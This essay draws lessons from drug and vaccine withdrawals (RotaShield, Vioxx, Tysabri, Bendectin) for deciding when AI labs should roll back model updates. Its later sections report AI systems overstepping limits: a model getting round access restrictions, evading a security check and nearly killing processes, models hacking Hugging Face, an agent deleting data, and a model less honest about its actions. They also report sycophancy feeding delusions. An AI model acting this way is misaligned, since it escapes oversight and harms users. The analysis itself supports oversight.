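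By July 7, 1999, VAERS had received 15 reports of intussusception after the rotavirus vaccine, which wasn't an unusual number. Doctors had given about 1.5 million doses by June 1, and in New York, before the vaccine, 51 of every 100,000 infants were hospitalized with the condition each year. From these figures, CDC calculated that 14 to 16 infants should have developed it by coincidence in the week after a dose. VAERS had 11 comparable reports.

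The timing was more suspicious, because 12 of the 15 infants became ill within a week of a dose, all between day 3 and day 7. Doctors may be more likely to report an illness that closely follows a vaccination, which would explain some of the clustering, but not why none of the cases began on day 1 or 2. CDC also knew that VAERS receives reports of only some cases, so 11 reports might represent many more.

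CDC then looked at two sources that didn't depend on anyone sending a report. Among infants insured by Kaiser Permanente in Northern California, the rate of the condition in the week after vaccination was 5.7 times the rate in unvaccinated infants, after adjusting for age. But this figure came from a single case, and its 95% confidence interval ran from 0.7 to 50. In Minnesota, three infants developed the condition within a week of a dose, almost the same rate as in California.

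CDC acknowledged that this evidence was inconclusive but recommended postponing the vaccine until November, and Wyeth stopped distributing it. A pause then would do unusually little harm because the rotavirus season was still four to six months away in most of the country, and CDC expected better data before it began.

#### The case-control study

The better data came from an investigation that had begun on May 27, after only nine reports. Murphy, Gargiullo and colleagues (2001), in *Intussusception among infants given an oral rotavirus vaccine*, searched hospital records in 19 states and found 429 infants with intussusception whom they could match with healthy infants. They aimed for four matches per case, all of the same age and born at the same hospital, and checked when each child had received the vaccine.

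Of the infants with intussusception, 17.2% had received RotaShield at some point, compared with 12.8% of the controls, an odds ratio of only about 1.4. But when Murphy and colleagues looked at the period from 3 to 14 days after the first dose, the adjusted odds ratio was 21.7, with a 95% interval of 9.6 to 48.9. A self-controlled analysis of the same outbreak gave a similar estimate of 29.4. An analyst who ignored the timing would have seen a weak association and might have dismissed it.

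On October 22, 1999, CDC's advisory committee withdrew its recommendation. Wyeth took the vaccine off the market that month, on October 15 according to *The dichotomy of pathogens and allergens in vaccination approaches*. By then, the number of confirmed cases had risen from 15 to 101, although vaccination had largely stopped in July. Most of the new reports were presumably about older cases that doctors remembered after hearing the news.

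#### What the withdrawal cost

Murphy and colleagues estimated that a full national programme would cause one case of intussusception for every 4,670 to 9,474 infants vaccinated. With about 4 million births a year, that is roughly 420 to 860 cases annually. Rotavirus caused more than 50,000 hospital admissions a year in the United States, and in trials RotaShield had prevented almost all admissions for the virus. If we count only hospital admissions, American children might well have been better off with the vaccine.

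CDC says it made the decision because intussusception is serious and doctors believed oral rehydration could prevent most severe complications of rotavirus. Those reasons were much less persuasive in countries where children with diarrhoea often couldn't get treatment. CDC's *Withdrawal of Rotavirus Vaccine Recommendation* warned that the American decision might not suit places with more rotavirus disease. But *Rotavirus vaccination and intussusception* (Yen, Healy and colleagues, 2016) reports that further studies in developing countries never took place, partly because some governments were reluctant to test a product that had been withdrawn in the United States.

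*Balancing safety, efficacy and cost* accepts that the withdrawal was prudent in the United States but argues that not using RotaShield elsewhere may have led to millions of deaths. That is possible, since rotavirus was killing about 600,000 people a year, mostly children in poor countries. However, the figure depends on the vaccine reaching a large share of those children quickly and working well in them, and nobody had established that it would. Intussusception is also more dangerous where surgery is hard to get.

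The United States did not recommend another rotavirus vaccine until 2006. Before licensing the successors, RotaTeq and Rotarix, the FDA required trials large enough to rule out a risk like RotaShield's, and each trial enrolled more than 60,000 infants. *Safety and Efficacy of an Attenuated Vaccine against Severe Rotavirus Gastroenteritis* (2006) reported six cases of intussusception among infants given Rotarix and seven among those given a placebo.

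Even these trials were too small to find the remaining risk. *Global Experience With Rotavirus Vaccines* reports that the trials could not have detected an increase smaller than 1 in 10,000, and that later surveillance in several countries found 1 to 6 additional cases per 100,000 infants. At that rate, the roughly 32,000 vaccinated infants in the Rotarix trial would have had 0.3 to 2 additional cases.

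This time, health authorities kept the vaccines. Yen and colleagues estimate that vaccinating the children born in one year in Mexico would prevent 663 deaths from diarrhoea and cause 2 from intussusception. *Mortality reduction benefits and intussusception risks of rotavirus vaccination*, a model of 135 low-income and middle-income countries, estimates a total of 74,000 deaths prevented and 201 caused.

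### Rofecoxib: a common harm that needed a trial

In 1999 Merck began selling rofecoxib (Vioxx), a painkiller for conditions such as arthritis that was designed to cause fewer stomach ulcers than older drugs. Rofecoxib caused heart attacks and strokes, but so do age, smoking and high blood pressure, so a doctor whose 65-year-old patient had a heart attack while taking it had little reason to suspect the drug.

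An early trial found more cardiovascular events in patients taking a high dose of rofecoxib than in those taking naproxen, an older painkiller. But naproxen makes blood platelets less sticky, so it might have been protecting the heart. Because the trial had no placebo group, it couldn't show whether rofecoxib was causing the extra events or naproxen was preventing some. Pooled results from other trials showed no significant difference, and observational studies gave conflicting results.

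The trial that settled the question was designed to test whether three years of rofecoxib would prevent growths in the bowel. *Cardiovascular Events Associated with Rofecoxib in a Colorectal Adenoma Chemoprevention Trial* (Bresalier, Sandler and colleagues, 2005) describes how the trial randomly assigned 1,287 people to the drug and 1,299 to a placebo. A committee that didn't know which treatment each patient was taking decided whether each suspected heart attack, stroke or other serious clot counted.

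| | Rofecoxib | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 1,287 | 1,299 |
| Confirmed events | 46 | 26 |
| Events per 100 patient-years | 1.50 | 0.78 |
| Deaths from any cause | 10 | 10 |

The relative risk was 1.92, with a 95% interval of 1.19 to 3.11. The trial had no formal stopping rule, but its safety board and steering committee recommended ending it. It stopped on September 30, 2004, about two months early, and Merck withdrew the drug worldwide.

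Nobody could have noticed this from individual cases, because a doctor with 100 such patients would have seen one additional event about every 17 months, among others that would have happened anyway. Yet rofecoxib caused harm much more often than RotaShield did, with roughly one additional event for every 140 people who took it for a year, compared with one for every 5,000 to 10,000 infants given the vaccine. Reports exposed RotaShield's harm because the vaccine multiplied the risk of a rare condition more than twentyfold for a couple of weeks, whereas rofecoxib only doubled the risk of a common one.

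The event rates in the two groups were similar for the first 18 months, so a one-year trial would probably have found nothing. But Bresalier and colleagues made this comparison after seeing the data, and with so few events it is weak evidence that the drug was safe at first. MDedge's *Merck trial confirms Vioxx's CV toxicity* notes that the trial's statistical analysis drew criticism. After researchers followed the patients for at least another year off the drug, the totals were 76 events in the drug group and 46 in the comparison group, which still suggested a substantial increase in risk.

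The trial was also too small to show who could take rofecoxib safely. Among patients who already had symptoms of cardiovascular disease, the relative risk was 9.59, but the confidence interval ran from 1.36 to 416.

### Natalizumab: withdrawn after two cases, then brought back

Natalizumab, sold as Tysabri, is an antibody that keeps certain immune cells out of the brain. Patients with multiple sclerosis receive it as an infusion every four weeks. The FDA approved it in November 2004 after trials in which it reduced relapses by 66% compared with a placebo.

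On February 18, 2005, Biogen Idec told the FDA that patients in a long-term trial of its drug Tysabri appeared to have progressive multifocal leukoencephalopathy (PML), an often fatal brain infection with no known effective treatment. Ten days later, FDA's *Suspended Marketing of Tysabri (natalizumab)* announced that the company had stopped giving the drug in trials and was suspending sales after two cases of PML, one of them fatal.

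Two cases were enough to withdraw natalizumab because PML hardly ever occurs in people with normal immune systems, and neither patient had a known risk factor. The drug also acts on the immune system, which made a link biologically plausible, although the FDA described the relationship as unknown. Both patients had been taking the drug for more than two years, so the harm was slow to appear, but PML is so rare that coincidence was still implausible.

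Investigators had not identified any cases of PML in the trials before approval. Only about 1,100 people with multiple sclerosis had taken the drug for a year or more by then.

Biogen Idec searched its trial records for missed cases and found that a third patient, who had Crohn's disease, had died of PML. In March 2006, an FDA advisory committee voted unanimously to bring natalizumab back because it worked so well against relapses. The FDA approved its return that June, for use on its own. Both patients with multiple sclerosis had been taking it with interferon.

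Natalizumab returned to the market under a programme called TOUCH. Jones and Katz describe the programme from the FDA's perspective in *Progressive Multifocal Leukoencephalopathy (PML) in Natalizumab-Treated Patients*. Every patient, prescriber and infusion centre in the United States must enrol. Before each infusion, staff go through a checklist, and if any answer suggests a problem, they can't give the drug until the prescriber specifically permits it. If a centre doesn't return a patient's checklist, the company generally stops sending the drug for that patient. Prescribers must also renew their authorisation every six months.

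#### Working out who was at risk

TOUCH gave the FDA the number of PML cases and the number of people treated. Researchers used these figures and data from other countries to gradually work out which patients were most at risk. FDA's *New risk factor for Progressive Multifocal Leukoencephalopathy (PML) associated with Tysabri (natalizumab)* (2012) lists three risk factors: more than two years of treatment, earlier use of drugs that suppress the immune system, and antibodies to JC virus, the common and usually harmless virus that causes PML.

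The table gives the estimated number of PML cases per 1,000 patients who have the antibodies.

| Time on natalizumab | No earlier immunosuppressant | Earlier immunosuppressant |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 24 months | Less than 1 | 2 |
| 25 to 48 months | 4 | 11 |

A blood test can detect the antibodies, so a doctor can tell a patient whether the risk is closer to 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100. A patient who tests negative has a lower risk, but not zero, because the test misses about 3% of people who have the antibodies and an uninfected patient can catch the virus later.

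Interferon, which had looked suspicious in 2005, isn't among the three factors. Two or three cases were enough to implicate the drug, but finding out which patients were at risk took many more cases and almost six years after it returned to the market. By January 2012, there had been 201 cases among about 96,600 patients worldwide, or about 2 per 1,000. That is at least ten times the risk that led to RotaShield's withdrawal. The FDA accepted this risk because multiple sclerosis is disabling and some patients can't take the alternatives or don't respond to them. Jones and Katz, who ended their slides by asking "Does it really help?", were not sure how much the restrictions achieved.

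### Bendectin: a withdrawal that later evidence did not support

Bendectin was a pill for nausea in pregnancy, sold in the United States from 1956. At its peak, as many as a quarter of pregnant Americans took it. From the late 1960s, doctors wrote to medical journals about babies with birth defects whose mothers had taken it. It was natural to suspect the drug, because thalidomide, which women had also taken for nausea, had caused birth defects.

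Some babies exposed to Bendectin were also bound to have birth defects by coincidence. *Bendectin* (Brent, 1995) estimates that about 30 million pregnancies were exposed to the drug. Even if it were harmless, about 10,000 of those babies would have had limb defects and 240,000 heart defects. Thalidomide caused a recognisable pattern of malformations, but lawyers blamed Bendectin for many unrelated ones, from club feet to deafness.

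*FDA Approval of Doxylamine–Pyridoxine Therapy for Use in Pregnancy* (Slaughter, Hearns-Stokes and colleagues, 2014) reports that an FDA committee reviewed 13 studies in 1980 and unanimously concluded that the data didn't show an association. Eleven of the studies found no link, and two suggested a weak one. The lawsuits continued. By 1983, according to the same paper, more than 300 were pending, and the manufacturer, Merrell Dow, was paying $10 million a year for insurance, only $3 million less than its income from the drug. It stopped selling Bendectin on June 9, 1983, according to FDA's *Determination That Bendectin Was Not Withdrawn From Sale for Reasons of Safety* (1999).

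Later research supported the committee. McKeigue, Lamm and colleagues (1994), in *Bendectin and birth defects*, combined 27 studies and found a relative risk of 0.95 for any malformation, with a 95% interval of 0.88 to 1.04. Kutcher, Engle and colleagues (2003), in *Bendectin and birth defects. II*, found no decline in birth defects in national data after Bendectin left the market, although a decline would be expected if the drug had been a major cause.

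Some of these researchers had taken sides in the lawsuits. Brent testified for the manufacturer in four of them, and he lists Steven Lamm, a co-author of both the 1994 and the 2003 papers, among the other defence experts. Lenz and McBride, the two doctors who had first warned about thalidomide, also testified, Lenz for the defence and McBride for the families. But the FDA's committee had reached the same conclusion before most of the lawsuits, and the pooled estimate makes a large overall effect unlikely.

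A drug can easily appear linked to a harm it doesn't cause. In a study of 31,564 newborns in California, three of the 58 categories of malformation tested were significantly associated with Bendectin, about as many as chance alone would produce.

Withdrawing Bendectin probably harmed some women. Hospital admissions for nausea and vomiting in pregnancy rose from 7 per 1,000 births in 1974–1980 to 15 or 16 in 1981–1987. If the withdrawal caused the whole increase, it led to about 30,000 additional admissions a year. Changes in hospital practice may explain part of the increase, and some women were still taking the drug early in the second period. About 30 years after the withdrawal, the FDA approved the same combination of ingredients under the name Diclegis.

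### Which AI harms would stand out in reports?

Reports are most convincing when the harm is rare without the product, looks different from ordinary misfortunes and follows soon after use. A lab also has to distinguish evidence that its chatbot can cause a harm from evidence that an update made that harm more common. The doubling in the running example is a relative risk of 2, about the same as rofecoxib's. If version A already causes the harm, even a very distinctive one, a few reports about version B won't reveal the doubling.

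| Harm | Common without the chatbot? | Distinctive? | How soon? | Closest history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent deletes a database | Uncommon, though people do it too | Very, because the log contains the command | Seconds | RotaShield |
| Delusion fed by flattery | Psychosis is fairly common | Partly, if the transcript survives | Weeks or months | Between natalizumab and rofecoxib |
| Suicide | Yes | Rarely | Varies | Rofecoxib |

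**Harmful agent actions** pass the test most easily. When an agent wiped PocketOS's data in nine seconds, the cause was clear without a case-control study. If version B started doing something that no earlier version had done, such as deleting backups to conceal a mistake, two or three reports could justify suspending it, as they did for natalizumab. Slower damage is harder to trace. If an agent writes code with a subtle security flaw and a thief exploits it six months later, the company may never suspect the agent, because human programmers leave such flaws too.

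Reports can reveal that a chatbot feeds **delusions**, but delusions develop too slowly for reports to be a good guide to which update is responsible. The people who emailed Sam Altman in March 2025 described very similar experiences, and that cluster deserves as much attention as the 12 infants who fell ill between day 3 and day 7. But a delusion about AI doesn't prove that AI caused it, as the Vanderbilt records showed. The transcript is better evidence than the diagnosis because it shows whether the model endorsed the belief.

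**Suicide** fails the test for the same reason as heart attacks. Worldwide, about 9 people in 100,000 die by suicide each year. At that rate, about 220 of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users would die by suicide every day even if the chatbot had no effect. Many would have used it recently, and some would have told it about their distress. As with birth defects after Bendectin, newspapers could keep finding tragic cases whether or not the product was to blame.

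A chatbot could also be causing many deaths without the total looking unusual, as rofecoxib did with heart attacks. A lab would need a randomised comparison to detect this, like the trial that revealed rofecoxib's risk. In that trial, doctors saw patients regularly and recorded what happened to them, but a lab with a holdback group usually wouldn't know which users had died unless it linked accounts to death records.

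Transcripts are still worth reading after a suicide because they may show what the model did, such as discouraging the user from telling their family. The lab can fix that behaviour without first proving that it caused the death. Reports of birth defects after Bendectin use contained no comparable evidence of what the drug had done.

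## When should an update be rolled back?

A regulator that suspects a drug is causing harm can add a warning, restrict who receives the drug or take it off the market. An AI lab has more options, and most of them take effect within a day.

### The range of responses

The table runs roughly from the narrowest response to the most drastic. The timings are rough estimates, except for the April 2025 rollback.

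| Response | Time to take effect | How easily the lab can undo it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit the system prompt | Hours | Very easily | Only partly counteracts behaviour that comes from training |
| Reroute sensitive conversations to a safer model | Hours, if the lab already has a router | Very easily | Misses conversations that the classifier doesn't recognise |
| Restrict some users or tools | Minutes to hours | Easily | The lab must know which users or tools are involved |
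| Freeze the rollout | Minutes | Very easily | People already on the new version stay on it |
| Roll back | About a day for ChatGPT in April 2025 | Easily, while both versions still run | Brings back the old version's faults |
| Switch off the product | Minutes | Easily | Everyone loses it, including people it helps |
| Retire the model | Usually weeks, to give users notice | Possible while the lab keeps the model | Upsets people who are attached to it |

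A lab can use some of the quicker responses only if it prepared them before release. For example, OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra so that the company can make the model more cautious with users flagged as potentially high-risk, without changing it for everyone else. That setting is meant to counter misuse. A similar one for users who show signs of psychosis would be useful, but the lab would first have to recognise those users.

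Editing the system prompt is quick, but the edit is itself a model update and can cause new problems, as Anthropic's 100-word limit did in Claude Code. A lab rushing to fix a harm will be tempted to skip the tests that might reveal these problems.

A narrow fix also requires the lab to know which part of an update is at fault. Anthropic tested Claude Code's prompt by removing lines to see what each one did, so it could withdraw the word limit and keep Opus 4.7, the new model it had released on the same day as the limit. OpenAI couldn't withdraw one change separately in April 2025, because it had trained several changes into a single model.

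### How fast have other labs reversed changes?

The fastest well-documented case is from xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7, 2025, xAI changed code that affected how Grok responded to posts on the social network X. The change accidentally brought back old instructions, and Grok was soon calling itself "MechaHitler". According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, the update was live for 16 hours before xAI temporarily disabled the chatbot on X. The company then removed the old code and published the new system prompt.

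Grok had caused a scandal two months earlier by repeatedly raising false claims of "white genocide" in South Africa. Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reports that xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the system prompt. By xAI's account, neither failure came from new training, so a lab that reserves careful rollouts for newly trained models would have missed both.

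Anthropic took much longer to reverse its three Claude Code changes. Users began complaining soon after it lowered the default amount of reasoning on March 4, 2026. Anthropic first tried to make the setting easier to notice and change, but most users kept the default, and it didn't restore the old one until April 7. Trying the milder fix first probably delayed the reversal by weeks.

The bug that discarded Claude's earlier reasoning took over a week to diagnose, partly because two unrelated experiments made it hard for staff to reproduce. Anthropic credits users who sent feedback or posted examples that its engineers could reproduce.

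Both companies reversed their changes quickly once they had decided to. When a harm is rare and severe, a lab will often have to decide whether to roll back an update before it knows what is causing the harm.

### The expected cost of waiting

Suppose version B has replaced A for everyone in the running example when a statistical test raises an alarm. Staff think there is a 20% chance that B has doubled the severe harm, and they need seven days to find out. If they leave B in place while they investigate, the expected number of additional cases is

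0.2 × 100 × 7 = 140.

This is an average over an 80% chance that waiting injures nobody and a 20% chance that it injures 700 people.

The lab should compare the 140 cases with what it would lose by rolling back. Let p be the chance that B is harmful, h the number of additional harms a day if it is, and d the number of days needed to find out. Let b be the daily value of B's other benefits, and s the one-off cost of switching versions. Rolling back is better if

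p × h × d > b × d + s.

The harms a rollback would cause and those it would prevent must be measured in the same unit. Suppose that B also prevents 10 equally severe harms of another kind each day, and that switching has no downsides of its own. Rolling back for a week would then cause 70 harms and prevent 140 on average, so the lab should roll back. If B prevented 30 such harms a day, rolling back would cause 210, and the lab should keep B while it investigates.

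When s is small, d cancels out and the rule becomes p > b ÷ h. The lab should roll back if p is above 10% in the first case and above 30% in the second. A longer investigation makes the wrong choice worse but doesn't change which choice is better.

B's benefits are often only better answers or a more pleasant tone, which are hard to weigh against a suicide. The comparison is easier when the harm is expressed as a rate. B handles 700 million conversations in seven days, so 140 expected cases is one for every 5 million conversations. The lab has to decide whether B improves those 5 million conversations enough to justify one severe injury, and a slightly friendlier tone surely doesn't.

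#### Where the 20% comes from

When a good test raises an alarm, the chance that the update is harmful may be only 20%. Suppose that one update in 65 doubles the rate of severe harm, and that the test has a 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% chance of catching a doubling. In 65 updates, the lab should expect 0.8 true alarms from the harmful update and 3.2 false ones from the other 64. The chance that an alarm is true is therefore 0.8 ÷ 4, or 20%.

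The one-in-65 figure is invented, and a real lab could only roughly estimate its own. It could start with its record of past updates and adjust the estimate for the kind of change. For instance, a new reward signal based on user ratings deserves more suspicion than a spelling fix. Replaying the suspicious conversations could then raise or lower the 20% figure within hours.

#### A partial rollback

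The lab can roll back partially, returning 99% of traffic to A and leaving a random 1% on B. This reduces the expected number of additional cases over seven days from 140 to 1.4 and lets the lab continue comparing the two versions. After a full rollback, new evidence would come only from replays and late reports.

At 1% of traffic, the test may take longer. If the lab learns of only 6% of cases, it needs about 67 days to confirm a doubling, as calculated earlier, but the expected number of additional cases is still only about 13.

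A partial rollback leaves some people on B, the version the lab suspects of causing severe harm. Moving the most vulnerable users off B would protect them, but it would also remove most of the cases the test needs. Leaving people on B is therefore easiest to defend when the suspicion is weak. If the lab has already found in its logs that B deleted companies' backups, it gains nothing by waiting for more cases.

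### The case against acting on weak signals

With the figures above, four out of five rollbacks would be unnecessary. Some would withdraw updates that had made the model safer. People would then suffer harms that the update would have prevented, but nobody would attribute them to the rollback, because they would look like part of version A's normal background rate. Bendectin's withdrawal caused hidden harms of this kind.

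If a lab tracked hundreds of harms without correcting for the number of tests, and rolled back after every alarm, it would rarely improve its model. A newspaper story or an organised campaign of complaints could also trigger a rollback.

A rollback rule that is too sensitive may also discourage people from looking for harm. If every suspicion forces a disruptive rollback, engineers who have worked on an update for months will be reluctant to add another classifier to detect harm, and managers may pressure staff to label cases as unrelated to the update.

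These are good reasons not to order a full rollback after every alarm, but much weaker reasons to do nothing, because a freeze has few downsides and a partial rollback removes nearly all the expected harm. The lab can respond to a weak signal with a less disruptive measure and keep the more disruptive ones for stronger evidence.

Very large harms justify action on even weaker evidence. If there is a 1% chance that an update would help someone kill 10,000 people, the expected loss is 100 deaths, and the lab can't wait for a first case. OpenAI follows a similar rule for dangerous abilities. According to its Frontier Governance Framework, it has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it couldn't rule out that they had, even without direct evidence.

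### Setting the thresholds before launch

A lab should decide before launch what evidence would make it roll back, because the decision becomes harder afterwards. By then, B has enthusiastic users and good commercial numbers, and its engineers have a stake in its success. The lab will also be tempted to wait for one more day of data. In April 2025, OpenAI gave good numbers more weight than its testers' unease even before launch.

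More disruptive responses could have higher thresholds. The table gives an invented plan for one severe harm, using the e-values described earlier.

| Evidence about version B | Response |
|---|---|
| The lab loses its case counts or its comparison with the holdback group for a day | Freeze the rollout until monitoring works again |
| The e-value reaches 4 | Freeze the rollout and start an investigation |
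| The e-value reaches 20 | Return all but 1% of traffic to A |
| Staff confirm two cases of a severe harm that no earlier version caused | Disable the tool involved or roll back completely |

If B is no worse than A, the e-value has at most a 25% chance of ever reaching 4 and at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. The lab can accept frequent false alarms at the first level because a freeze does little harm. If B is harmful, the e-value will typically reach 4 in about half the time it takes to reach 20, which gives the lab time to investigate.

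Labs already set some thresholds in advance, but mostly for what a model can do. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks, a model's hacking ability is "Critical" if the model can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on protected targets when given only a broad goal.

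These criteria affected a decision by OpenAI in August 2026. After internal tests, the company said it could not rule out Critical ability in its forthcoming Astra model. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI expanded safety testing and paused internal activities that didn't meet stricter security requirements.

The closest thing OpenAI has published to a rollback rule based on injury rates is a promise in the Frontier Governance Framework. When the company accepts a model's risks, it will record its reasons and the foreseeable conditions under which those reasons might no longer hold. These conditions could work as a rollback rule if they were specific enough, but the framework doesn't set a number of injuries, or a rise in their rate, that would require a rollback.

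#### Who should decide

It should be easier to stop an update than to restart it. Any safety engineer on duty, day or night, should be able to freeze or reverse a rollout without asking permission. If B is harmful, waiting eight hours overnight for an executive's approval would allow about 33 more cases, while an unnecessary freeze would cause a short delay. Restarting is less urgent, so the lab can require approval from someone senior who didn't work on the update and isn't judged by its success. Similarly, natalizumab's maker suspended sales itself but needed the FDA's approval to resume them.

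OpenAI's framework doesn't specify who can order a rollback. It makes OpenAI OpCo LLC responsible for complying with California's law and gives the board of OpenAI Ireland Limited oversight of these risks in the EU. A board can check that a rollback procedure exists but is too slow to carry it out.

Some researchers want people outside the company to have a say. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford welcomes OpenAI's willingness to stop a release but argues that such choices shouldn't depend solely on a voluntary process. Denis Newman-Griffis of the University of Sheffield calls for enforceable limits that governments, not AI companies, would set.

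A regulator would be too slow to make the first decision, because it would need days to learn what the lab already knows. It would be more useful as a backup. The lab could stop an update on its own authority but would have to tell the regulator, and the regulator could order a rollback if the lab ignored its own thresholds.

### What a rollback costs

A rollback removes the whole update, including any safety improvements. OpenAI's October 2025 update to GPT-5 cut bad replies in conversations about psychosis or suicide by an estimated 65%. If the same update had also made an agent slightly more likely to delete files, reversing it would have removed that added risk but brought back the bad replies. Rerouting conversations or disabling one tool might have made a full rollback unnecessary.

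The older version has faults too. The one OpenAI restored in April 2025, for example, was also sycophantic. Users may even demand such a version. OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025 but changed course within 24 hours because paying customers asked it to, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) notes that some people had become attached to GPT-4o, which was known for trying to please. By OpenAI's own measurements, the model it brought back was about three times as sycophantic as GPT-5, and the people who chose it were presumably those who liked that style most.

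#### Distress among attached users

Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and his colleagues studied how people react when a chatbot they like changes. According to Boles (2026), in *Chatbot attachment issues*, they analyzed 54,861 posts from Reddit forums about Replika and ChatGPT, comparing the 30 days before a change to each product with the 30 days after it. Replika, a companionship app, abruptly removed erotic roleplay in February 2023 after an Italian regulator raised concerns about children. In ChatGPT, GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o.

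| | Replika | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Negative posts before the change | 13% | 20% |
| Negative posts after the change | 38% | 33% |
| Posts about attachment-related loss that also mentioned mental health | About 20% | About 15% |

Users of both products wrote that their chatbot felt "gone" or had become "someone else". The mental health terms included "depressed", "suicide" and "can't cope".

The study shows that distress was common among people who posted, but it can't show how common it was among all users. People who post on these forums are often heavy users, and those who were upset had more reason to post after the change. The study also classified words and did not assess anyone's health. Two differences could explain equally well why the reaction to GPT-5 was milder than the reaction to Replika's change. OpenAI had announced GPT-5 in advance, whereas Replika's change was sudden,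 and Replika is designed for intimate relationships.

Both changes introduced new versions, whereas a rollback returns people to a version they have already used. A rollback after four days should therefore upset few of them. After six months, people are used to the newer version, and withdrawing it may cause as much grief as the original update did. This is another reason to look for harm early in a rollout.

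OpenAI's second attempt to retire GPT-4o was slower. OpenAI (2026) announced on January 29 that the model would leave ChatGPT on February 13. By then, it had added ways to adjust ChatGPT's warmth and enthusiasm, and only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. Out of 900 million weekly users, that would be 900,000 people. The percentage understates GPT-4o's popularity if it includes free users, because OpenAI had restored the model only for paying users.

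Some of those people may have been vulnerable, so the lab should also count the harm from withdrawing a model. Suppose, for illustration, that a sudden withdrawal caused a severe crisis in 1 in 10,000 of 900,000 attached users. That would be 90 cases, nearly as many as one day's delay causes in the running example.

Giving notice probably reduces the distress, but a lab can't give two weeks' notice of an urgent rollback. At 100 additional cases a day, waiting 15 days, as OpenAI did between announcing GPT-4o's retirement and carrying it out, would result in 1,500 additional cases. The lab could instead explain the rollback immediately, keep users' conversations and memories intact, and offer extra support to people who seem distressed.

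Even a careful retirement only postpones the problem if the replacement is soon retired too. OpenAI used feedback about GPT-4o to shape GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, but it retired GPT-5.1 on March 11, less than a month after GPT-4o, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6* (Blake, 2026) reported in November that fans of GPT-5.6 were mourning it too and considered GPT-6.2 inferior.

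#### Weights that are already public

A lab can reverse an update only if it runs the model on its own computers. Once it publishes the weights, anyone can keep a copy, and the lab can't delete those copies. In July 2025, Sam Altman gave this as a reason for delaying an open model. In late 2025, Google removed its Gemma model from AI Studio, a website for developers, after a US senator complained that the model had invented an allegation against her. Anyone who had already downloaded Gemma could still use it.

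The expected-loss rule is much stricter for open weights because the lab can't limit d to seven days. The harm may continue for as long as people use the model. The lab can publish a corrected version and ask people to switch, but it can't make them.

### A pause and a limited return

OpenAI's most informative reversal in 2026 involved a model the public had never used. The company had built it to work alone for very long periods, and it had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known geometry problem. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes what happened when a limited number of staff began using it.

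In one case, the model was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. Its instructions were to post its results only to OpenAI's internal Slack, but it got around restrictions on outside access and submitted them to the contest's public website, as entrants were supposed to do under the contest rules. In another case, it tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem and evaded a security check that had stopped its first attempt.

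OpenAI's existing tests had not captured these behaviours, so it paused access to the model, then turned the observed failures into new tests. It also found that the model became worse at remembering instructions during long tasks, and trained it to remember them better. A new monitor follows the whole sequence of actions, because each step can look acceptable even when the sequence does not. If the monitor detects signs of trouble, it can pause the session until the user has checked it.

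Before restoring access, OpenAI replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, with the new safeguards in place. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and reviewers judged all the missed ones to be low severity. OpenAI then allowed limited internal use. In July, several weeks later, it reported no serious circumvention of the safeguards since access was restored.

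This sequence is a good model for bringing back a suspended update, but the evidence for safety is thin. OpenAI doesn't give the number of replays or the share of actions the monitor caught, and the model might not repeat its mistake in a replay. The "low-severity" label is also debatable. One of the missed actions was a command that would have stopped every process the model was allowed to stop on its machine, but it timed out before it ran. A lab that wants to learn from near misses should grade them by the harm they could have caused.

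The pause couldn't undo everything either. OpenAI quickly closed the contest submission, but other participants had already seen the method, and six later record-setting entries cited it. The method's spread was harmless, but leaking a password or deleting a database would be just as hard to undo.

A lab also can't use its power to pause until it knows something is wrong. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face in July 2026 and that OpenAI didn't find out for a week. It then stopped training new models for two weeks while it added monitoring of its agents and better isolated its test environments.

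### Stopping before release

In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled an update before release, which avoided the need for a rollback. GPT-6.1 Astra was due in ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, in October, but researchers raised safety concerns during internal testing, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model fell short in "staying within scope and authorisation" and in how it told users about its work, as quoted in IANS's *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (2026).

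Pearl (2026), in *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety*, relays the Wall Street Journal's report that the model was less "lazy" than before but worse at being honest about its actions and asking permission. These changes may be related, since training a model to finish more tasks may also make it less likely to stop and ask. OpenAI has not said whether that caused the regression.

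Cancelling the release was much less disruptive than a rollback would have been. No customer had come to depend on GPT-6.1 Astra or grown attached to it, and users kept the version they had. OpenAI could also take as long as it liked to investigate, because the delay harmed nobody outside the company. For the same concern, a lab should therefore need less evidence to cancel an update than to roll one back.

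OpenAI published no failure rates with the announcement, so outsiders can't tell how far the model fell short or how likely it was to cause harm. The failures must have been common enough for internal tests to find them, and a harm that occurs twice in a million conversations would probably not have stopped the release.
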